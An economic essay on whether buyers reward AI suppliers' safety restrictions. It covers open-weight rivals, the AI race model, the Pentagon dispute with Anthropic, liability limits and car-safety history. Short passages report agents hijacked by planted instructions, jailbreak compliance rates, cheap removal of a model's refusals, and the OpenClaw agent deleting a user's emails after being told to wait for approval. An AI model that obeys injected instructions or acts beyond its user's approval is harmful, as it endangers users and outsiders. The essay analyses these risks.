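Outsiders could use the fact that the best model keeps changing. In November 2025, OpenAI's and Google's newest models beat Claude on some coding tests, and Anthropic retook most of the top places before the month was over. Cloud companies that sell several suppliers' models could measure how spending moves after each change. Suppose they found the following shares of new spending going to Claude:

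| Customers | When Claude is the best model | When a rival is the best model | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks and hospitals | 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| Other firms | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Ordinary firms in this example mostly switch to whichever model is better. Banks and hospitals stay with Claude for some other reason, which might be safety or might be that they take a year to approve any new supplier. The researchers could check by looking at banks that use OpenAI. If those banks are just as slow to leave when Claude is the better model, the loyalty comes from slow approvals. If banks move to Claude quickly but leave it slowly, safety is a better explanation.

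Prices offer another test. Claude cost considerably more than its rivals in late 2025, but it was also the best at many tasks, so quality could explain the higher price. If rival models became equally good at those tasks and businesses still paid more for Claude, the difference would need another explanation, such as security, habit or the difficulty of switching.

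## Competition from suppliers with fewer restrictions

A business that dislikes one supplier's restrictions can take its money to another. Critics of restricted AI build their main argument on this:

1. Some buyers value uses that a careful supplier blocks.
2. A rival can supply those uses.
3. Switching to the rival is cheap.
4. Careful suppliers will therefore keep losing customers until they loosen their limits or stop mattering.

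The first premise is true for drug developers and security teams, because Fable's filters make it much less valuable to them, but it is false for shoe shops.

The second is mostly true, with a delay. The rivals are often Chinese companies that release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. One of them, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

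How quickly a company can switch AI models depends on how it uses them. The delivery company DoorDash told two House committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Besides these premises, the conclusion depends on how much the dissatisfied buyers spend and whether the rival's product is worse in other ways.

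### When a buyer switches

A buyer compares what it has left after paying each supplier. If N₁ and P₁ are the net value and price of its present model, N₂ and P₂ are those of the rival, and S is the cost of switching spread over the months of use, the buyer switches when

(N₂ − P₂) − (N₁ − P₁) > S

Suppose a restricted model costs $30,000 a month and an unrestricted one costs $10,000. The unrestricted model is slightly less capable, needs more checking and is easier for attackers to hijack. Three invented customers might value them like this:

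| Buyer | N, restricted | Left after paying | N, unrestricted | Left after paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe chain | $80,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Bank | $60,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Security firm | $40,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 |

If switching is free, the shoe chain and the security firm leave and the bank stays. The shoe chain leaves only because the other model is cheaper. If both models cost $30,000, it would stay, but the security firm would still gain $30,000 a month by leaving. We therefore can't learn much about restrictions from the number of customers who leave unless we also know which ones left and what they would have done at equal prices.

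This market is split between the two suppliers because the buyers have different needs. It would shift towards the unrestricted supplier if revenue from its new customers paid for a model good enough to win the bank as well. The restricted supplier could win back the security firm by vetting it and removing the filters for it.

A single firm can also split its work between models. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says a company might well use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

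### A race with one winner

The best-known model of competition over safety, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is more pessimistic. In it, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

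A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n equally cautious teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

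s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
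| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and in this case having more teams does too. Information also raises it, because a team has more reason to gamble when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. AI companies publish their test scores, so their situation is probably closest to the last column.

This model is a poor description of selling software to businesses because it assumes one race with one winner, in which safety only slows a team down. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in *AI arms race*, that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world at all.

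A small change to the model can include this objection. Suppose customers reward safety enough to win back a share v of the ground it costs. The score becomes c − (1 − v)s, and in the simplest case the teams choose

s = µ/((1 − v)en)

With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70% if v, the share of the cost of safety that customers cover, is 0. It falls to 40% if v is 0.5 and to zero once v reaches 0.7, so a race to the top doesn't require customers to cover the whole cost. But v is probably high for measures that stop an agent from deleting the customer's files and close to 0 for a virology filter, so the original result still applies to the filter.

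### When markets reward care

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that companies have a profit motive to make their AI safe when buyers know how safe each product is, prefer safer ones and act on that preference. Lawsuits and regulation can add to the incentive.

They thought all of these incentives were weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't easily judge a complex model, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Much of the harm falls on third parties. Regulators struggle to keep up, and a company can move to another country to avoid them.

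Competition weakens the incentives further if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which each company either keeps up an acceptable level of safety work or doesn't. Some invented payoffs to one company show how it works:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company is careless | 12 | 5 |

Carelessness pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies end up with 5 when they could each have had 10. Now suppose lawsuits cost a careless company 2.5 in either case, so that the bottom row becomes 9.5 and 2.5. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a careful company also kept a few loyal customers when its rival was careless, raising the 2 to 2.5, being careful would never be the worse choice.

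Small changes in law or demand can therefore matter a lot, and so can trust between rivals. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have made carelessness too expensive. They admit that being first may not be worth much in AI, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners.

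### Why US firms use Chinese models

The rebuttal predicts that businesses will move to less restricted suppliers, and many US firms have adopted Chinese open-weight models. How many depends on the measure:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Downloads of open models over a year that went to Chinese models | 41% |
| Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in April 2026 | Over 40%, up from under 2% a year earlier |
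| AI-buying businesses that paid a platform serving open models, in July 2026 | 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January |

The first figure is from the House committees. The second is from 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The third is from Ramp, a company that tracks its customers' spending, as reported in Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

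Downloads are free and many come from hobbyists, while OpenRouter's users are mostly people who like to switch between models. Ramp's figure is the best guide to ordinary businesses, though it excludes firms that run models on their own machines. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found no sign that open models had reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's share of business customers rose to 43.5% in July.

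The committees' chairmen published their findings on DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, on November 20, 2026. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 customer-support conversations a day and summarise about 250,000 cases and calls. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a fact that became public only after an outside developer noticed it.

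The chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) attribute the trend to models that are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". Companies give similar reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The start-up Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek after its AI bill exceeded its payroll.

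The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. But 高's *美国科技企业悄然转向中国AI模型，Coinbase带头用上GLM与Kimi* reports that Coinbase also began sending each task to the cheapest suitable model and reusing stored results, so the Chinese models account for only part of the saving. Its engineers can still choose the leading models for complex planning.

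None of these firms mentions wanting a model that refuses less. They might be reluctant to say so, but customer support and code review involve few requests that an American supplier would block. Most of these firms, like the shoe chain in the example, switch suppliers to get a lower price.

Customisation is a more complicated reason. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built from Qwen, and said a specialised model could do the work at lower cost. The legal software firm Harvey trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further and reported that the result beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. A company needs the weights to do this freely, and Anthropic doesn't release Claude's. Open weights also let a firm keep its data on its own machines and avoid rules like Anthropic's 30-day retention. So suppliers' limits may have driven some firms away, but those limits covered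 access to weights and the handling of data, not the subjects a model will discuss.

The customers can also get open weights from American companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes new open models from Thinking Machines and Nvidia. But the best American model ranked tenth among open models in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

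Fable 5 sold poorly in Ramp's data. It accounted for 6% of the text that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Kharazian thinks businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. That is plausible, but restrictions could also have reduced sales. Fable had just returned from its suspension, it came with the retention rule, and GitHub had turned it off by default for businesses.

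### What buyers give up in security

Buyers of the cheaper models may lose more money to failures. In 2025, NIST tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In NIST's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

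Suppose attackers hijack a firm's agent once a year if it uses an American model and 12 times a year if it uses DeepSeek. If each hijacking costs the firm $1,000, using DeepSeek costs an extra $11,000 a year, which a lower price could easily offset. If the agent can move money and each hijacking costs $100,000, the extra cost is $1.1 million a year. Firms should therefore use the less secure model for jobs where it can do little damage. Summarizing support calls, as Airbnb does, is probably one such job.

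NIST also found that the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This finding matters much less to most buyers, because the person making such a request is usually trying to harm someone other than the buyer.

These results are old, and the commerce secretary used their publication to argue for American AI. NIST's 2026 test of GLM-5.2 was more favourable. It found that the model may be harder to hijack than other Chinese open models, although its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

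Anyone who runs an open model can also remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate from the committees' report that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The security firm in the example gains $50,000 a month by switching, so it would recover that cost in about three days.

A security team that switched to a less restricted supplier would still get a weaker model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objection in British and American government tests, but did much worse than the leading American models. According to NIST, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, scored 54.4%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US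 Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). A vetted security team that can get Mythos therefore has a good reason not to switch.

### The Pentagon and the supplier's power

The Pentagon did leave Anthropic because of its restrictions. In 2025 it had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon broke with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it also ruled out the two uses Anthropic had banned. By July, according to a Fortune headline, the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok.

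The customer could therefore switch to a rival. The direct loss was still small for Anthropic, since $200 million is about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect losses could be larger. In court filings in March, Anthropic executives said that two financial companies had refused to close deals worth $80 million in total unless they got the right to cancel. Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses because it was asking the court for help, but Nolan reports that its prospectus also warned investors that customers might demand extra contractual protections.

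Anthropic also gained some goodwill. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the break. Free downloads bring in little money by themselves, but the company's business sales grew very fast that spring.

The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the appeals court ruled against it in September by two votes to one. The second ruling didn't overturn the first because the courts were considering parallel designations under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

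That argument also applies outside the military. A supplier can retrain a model, change its filters or withdraw it. If the supplier has its own views about acceptable uses, it might do so just when the customer depends on the model most. So a model that has been reliable for years could still be a bad choice for a war. Avoiding even a 1% chance of a shutdown that would cost the buyer $100 million is worth $1 million.

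Anthropic replied in court that it had no access that would let it alter or disable Claude during military operations. Any supplier that hosts its own model can alter or disable it, whatever the supplier's principles, so the government's argument is a stronger reason to buy a model that the customer runs itself than to buy from OpenAI. But the government's worry had some basis, because a supplier that has already refused a customer once is more likely to use this power.

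Businesses have seen milder versions of the same problem, in which the supplier's control over a model reduced the customer's control. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and one of its filters secretly made its answers worse.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to update its safeguards, control who uses it or withdraw it. That loss of control makes open weights attractive to buyers worried about losing access, and a supplier can't offer this advantage while keeping its limits enforceable. But the advantage applies only to the version the buyer has downloaded. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced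 models.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has marketed Grok partly as a chatbot with fewer limits. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. The Pentagon announced xAI's contract about a week later, so xAI kept that customer despite the scandal.

A worse incident followed around the new year, when users of the social network X used Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. In the same month, xAI raised $20 billion from investors.

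Investors' money isn't sales, though. Bloomberg reported that xAI's revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's was about $1.4 billion, or about 13 times as much. Fewer limits had not made Grok businesses' favourite. This doesn't show that having fewer limits put businesses off, because xAI was also a younger company and Claude was better known for coding.

The images also show how a missing restriction can create problems for a company later. The people in the photographs weren't xAI's customers, so they couldn't punish it by leaving, but governments had other ways to punish it. xAI then added limits, although it hadn't needed them to attract users.

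### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, reported in January 2026 that more than 100,000 developers had marked it as a favourite on GitHub and that its site had drawn 2 million visitors in a week. It became popular largely because it could do so much without asking the user for permission.

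OpenClaw is not a model, and many people used it with Claude. Its success therefore shows demand for looser limits set by the buyer, not for a model that will discuss viruses.

OpenClaw was dangerous mostly to its users. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before deleting any. It lost track of that instruction and began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

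Businesses were more cautious than hobbyists. Wired reported in February 2026 that a Meta executive had told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs, and that several smaller companies had banned it too. One of them, Valere, later let its researchers test OpenClaw on an isolated computer. In March, the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

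This is good evidence that businesses value controllability. They rejected the unrestricted version even though it was free and popular, and a large company saw enough demand to build a restricted one. It doesn't show how much they would pay, because NemoClaw is also free. It is unclear whether the bans lasted once safer versions existed.

### Role-play and adult content

Individuals seek fewer limits more openly than businesses do, especially for role-play. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed through OpenRouter, and classed about 15% of all role-play as adult. By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that games and role-play made up only 0.4% of messages to ChatGPT.

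Some of this gap comes from who uses each service. Several role-play apps rely on OpenRouter, and long stories use a lot of text. Price also matters to people who chat for hours. But the gap is so large that many users probably chose open models because other models would refuse or spoil the story.

These users bring in little money per word. Z.ai charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash and Anthropic charges $40 for Fable 5.2, so Z.ai has to produce 80 times as much text to earn the same amount. A careful supplier can lose nearly all the role-play and keep most of the revenue, as long as businesses continue to pay for coding.

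Role-play was also less important for the Chinese models. It made up about a third of their text on OpenRouter, less than programming and other technical work. This fits the evidence from businesses that the Chinese models spread mainly because they are cheap and capable.

### Whether suppliers have loosened their limits

Suppliers may loosen their limits because they fear losing customers, even if few actually leave. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest example. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or release more dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

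Competition was part of the reason, as Kaplan said. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Dario Amodei had previously said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we’re just going to lose and stop existing as a company". In terms of the game that Askell and colleagues describe, Anthropic had decided that its rivals were unlikely to be careful and that being the only careful company would put it at too great a disadvantage.

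But in the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. It dropped a limit on its own pace that would have reduced sales to every customer, and kept a limit on two uses that few customers want. A company concerned about revenue would do roughly the same, although one concerned only with revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's demands.

OpenAI's 2025 safety policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but it later postponed the change.

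Other limits have tightened. Anthropic made its hacking filters stricter after the government suspended Fable 5, and OpenAI shelved a model that failed its alignment tests. Less restricted rivals are adding limits too. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also reserved the model's most sensitive hacking features for vetted partners, much as Anthropic does.

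The Chinese government may go further. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to allow the free release of basic models, review the security of advanced ones and keep the most sensitive inside China. If it does, foreign buyers will find it harder to get the most dangerous abilities from Chinese suppliers, which will weaken the second premise of the rebuttal. These restrictions would not affect the weights that buyers have already downloaded.

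## Harm to outsiders, which buyers do not pay to prevent

A firm choosing between a careful supplier and a careless one has little financial reason to consider the harm that either supplier's model might do to outsiders. The formula for N omits that harm because it includes only the buyer's own losses.

Suppose 1,000 firms buy an AI system, and a safeguard would cost each of them $100 a year in blocked or delayed work, or $100,000 in total. If the safeguard would prevent $1 million a year in expected harm to outsiders, it is worth ten times what it costs. But the firms would get none of that benefit, so each would save $100 a year by choosing an otherwise identical system without the safeguard.

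Each firm's share of the safeguard prevents $1,000 of harm. A firm would accept the $100 cost if courts made it pay for more than a tenth of that harm, or if it valued a stranger's dollar at more than ten cents of its own. Some firms may care that much, judging by the ethical concerns in the British government's survey. The outsiders could also pay the firms to accept the safeguard, but if a million people share the harm, each has only $1 a year at stake, and collecting each person's payment would cost more than that.

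A supplier's disclosures can leave out the same harm. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to publish a second document about that harm. This wouldn't make anyone pay for the harm, but it could help courts and lawmakers decide who should.

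### Whom each restriction protects

| Restriction | Who mostly benefits | Would a typical buyer pay for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer invented facts | The buyer | Yes |
| Sandboxes and spending caps | The buyer | Yes |
| Protection of personal data | The buyer and the people in the data | In part |
| Training against hate speech | The buyer and the people insulted | In part |
| Blocks on hacking help | Other organisations | Rarely |
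| Blocks on weapons help | Everyone | Rarely |
| Ban on mass surveillance | The people watched | Rarely |
| Blocks on copying the model | The supplier | No |

These categories are rough, because accuracy protects the buyer only when the buyer suffers from the mistakes. One of Chakravorti's examples of harm is a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. An agency may lose very little when it accuses an innocent person, so it will pay less for accuracy than the accused would.

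Privacy is similar. A hospital that leaks its records may face fines and lose patients, so it will pay for some protection. But it doesn't bear all the patients' losses, so it will probably buy less protection than they would want.

A bank that buys AI can also be a victim of hacking. It would like everyone else's model to refuse hacking requests, but it wants its own security team to have a model without that filter. This may be why customers told Daniela Amodei that they believed in cyber defence and still asked for Mythos.

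### Losing control of an AI system

Preventing loss of control over AI protects both the buyer and everyone else. Small failures hurt the user, as when OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails, but the worst ones could hurt everybody. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

Customers will pay to prevent the small failures, which may also prevent the large ones if both have the same cause. If agents delete emails because they lose track of instructions, for example, training them to keep to instructions might reduce both kinds of failure. But customers can only reward improvements they notice, so a supplier could remove the failures customers see and still sell a model that would behave badly once it had more power.

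Some of the danger also comes from work that AI models do without a customer. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. The company warns that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. A bank that uses Claude to read contracts cannot check for either problem.

Buyers have a stake in preventing a global disaster because they would be among the victims. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost each of a million firms $500,000, and that the chance would halve if every firm switched to a safer supplier. That reduction would be worth $250 a year to each firm. A firm that switched alone would reduce the risk by only about a millionth as much, which is worth a fortieth of a cent a year to it. So no firm would gain by paying even one cent a year to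 switch alone, even though all of them would gain from a rule that cost each firm $200 a year.

### Ford's safety campaign

The car industry has a much longer record of trying to sell safety. In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Buyers could also order seat belts and dashboard padding. Ford set aside a third of its advertising budget to promote safety, but it began to drop the theme in January, after Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. According to the usual account, given in The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, the campaign didn't increase sales and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

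Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, disputes the claim that Ford's 1956 safety campaign drove customers away. Ford's car sales fell 25.5% that year, but the industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence for the claim.

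Total sales are a poor measure of the campaign, however, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own. The optional features are better evidence, since customers chose and paid for them separately:

| Option | Year introduced | Ford buyers who ordered it in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
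| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The comparison overstates the padding's appeal, because the padding cost only $16 and an automatic transmission cost far more. Ford also supplied the belts and padding at cost, so their popularity doesn't show that they were profitable. On the other hand, demand for belts may have been higher than the orders suggest, because Ford ran short of them. It suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to making about 50 a month.

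Even buyers who wanted seat belts had trouble choosing good ones, which is another example of the lemons problem, in a product much simpler than a language model. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands in 1956 and found that two-thirds failed its minimum standards.

Later research found that car buyers do pay for safety. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered air bags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became more willing to pay as they heard about others' experiences. Boulding and Purohit (1996), in *The Price of Safety*, found that buyers valued air bags and antilock brakes roughly as if they were paying for a lower chance of death. *Rates of Time Preference and Consumer Valuations of Automobile Safety* estimated from data on almost 3,000 households that buyers acted as though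 a life were worth between $2.6 million and $3.7 million. At $3 million, a feature that cuts the chance of dying by one in 10,000 is worth $300 to a buyer.

These studies support the claim that firms will pay for accurate models and good sandboxes, which protect the firms themselves, as air bags protect the people in the car. They are not evidence that firms will pay for virology filters, which protect outsiders. A closer comparison would be whether buyers pay more for a car that does less damage to pedestrians.

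Car buyers also had better information than AI buyers do. By the mid-1950s, researchers at Cornell University were collecting detailed reports from police and doctors on crashes in several states. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A virology filter also blocks some of the work that a drug developer wants to buy, whereas a seat belt doesn't limit what a driver can use the car for.

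### Exhaust fumes

Exhaust controls are a better comparison for the virology filter, because most people who breathe a car's fumes don't own it. Carmakers adopted these controls widely only when the law required them. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, and federal standards followed for 1968 models. Most new American cars got catalytic converters in the 1975 model year, when stricter limits under the Clean Air Act took effect.

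Some drivers then ruined their converters by using leaded petrol, which was a few cents cheaper. People who remove the safeguards from open-weight models do much the same thing, though often for different reasons.

But controlling exhaust is easier than controlling AI. An inspector can measure what comes out of a tailpipe, while nobody can easily measure how much a model has raised the chance of a pandemic. Universal compliance also matters much less for cars. A city avoids most of the pollution if 95% of its cars have working converters. But if 95% of capable models refuse to help someone make a pathogen, that person will look for one of the other 5%.

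### Why airlines don't advertise safety

Airlines avoid mentioning safety in their advertising, even though passengers care about surviving a flight. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn believes this finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe".

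Gioino thinks Anthropic is making a similar mistake. One of its television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Advertisements like this may make the public more afraid of all AI, including Claude. But Gioino grants that warnings about risk have worked on engineers, investors and business customers, who see them as a sign of diligence.

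The airline comparison doesn't show that safety has no commercial value. Regulators hold all airlines to high standards, so an airline has little to gain by claiming to be safer than its competitors. AI suppliers differ more in safety, and a bank's security team will read technical documents that airline passengers wouldn't. The airline evidence also covers only what companies chose to advertise, not how much they lost when they mentioned safety. And a crash kills the airline's own customers, so even a large effect on ticket sales wouldn't show how AI buyers respond to risks to outsiders.

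### What liability and insurance can't cover

Courts can make a company take harm to outsiders into account by making it pay for the damage. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, who could sue without being its customers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't cover the full amount. The settlement was less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could afford it.

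A company can't pay more than it owns, however. Suppose a supplier's model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose only what their company is worth:

| Company's value | Owners' expected loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million | $10,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion |

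A safeguard that removed this risk for $3 billion a year would be worth far more to the world than it cost, but even the largest company's owners would lose money by paying for it. The smallest company has almost no financial reason to prevent the disaster. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose nothing more if the damage is ten times greater.

Victims could collect much less than the owners lost, because most of a company's market value would disappear along with its prospects. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers. These are promises to cover other people's losses without limit, but in practice Anthropic could pay only what it had left.

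Victims also have to prove which company was responsible. If they have a one-in-five chance of showing which model helped an attacker, the company's expected payments fall by another 80%. The company would pay nothing after a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Insurance makes more money available, but not enough for the worst cases. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". It also says the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have trouble insuring even smaller risks. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and notes that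 some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover AI losses too large for private insurers. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident and makes them share the cost of a severe one. Such a scheme would help victims get paid, but unless it charged riskier companies more, it would give them no extra reason to be careful, and taxpayers would bear much of the risk.

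### Reputation, shared risk and common rules

A supplier may still protect outsiders because it fears for its reputation. Customers might leave a company whose model helped somebody build a weapon, even if they suffered no harm themselves. The evidence so far is not very encouraging, since investors kept funding xAI during the scandal over Grok's images. But investors may be more forgiving than customers, and a mass killing would presumably damage a company's reputation far more than that scandal did.

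A supplier can also choose to protect people without being paid for it. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of its directors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company tells investors it may restrict or cancel a release for safety. Mowshowitz is less confident in the trust, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic also believes it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, which limits how cautious it is likely to be.

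One supplier's disaster could also hurt all the others, by frightening customers or provoking a ban. Suppose such a disaster would cost the industry $500 billion, and a safeguard at one supplier would lower the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is then worth $500 million to the industry. A supplier that expects to bear 40% of the industry's losses gains $200 million from it, while one that expects to bear 2% gains $10 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million, only the larger supplier has a financial reason to pay for it.

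The industry's shared interest can also lead it to hide a danger instead of reducing it. General Motors worried that Ford's talk of crashes would put people off driving. Ronan relays consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's account that General Motors executives pressed Ford to end its safety campaign. The official reason for ending it was Ford's falling sales, and it's unclear how much the pressure mattered.

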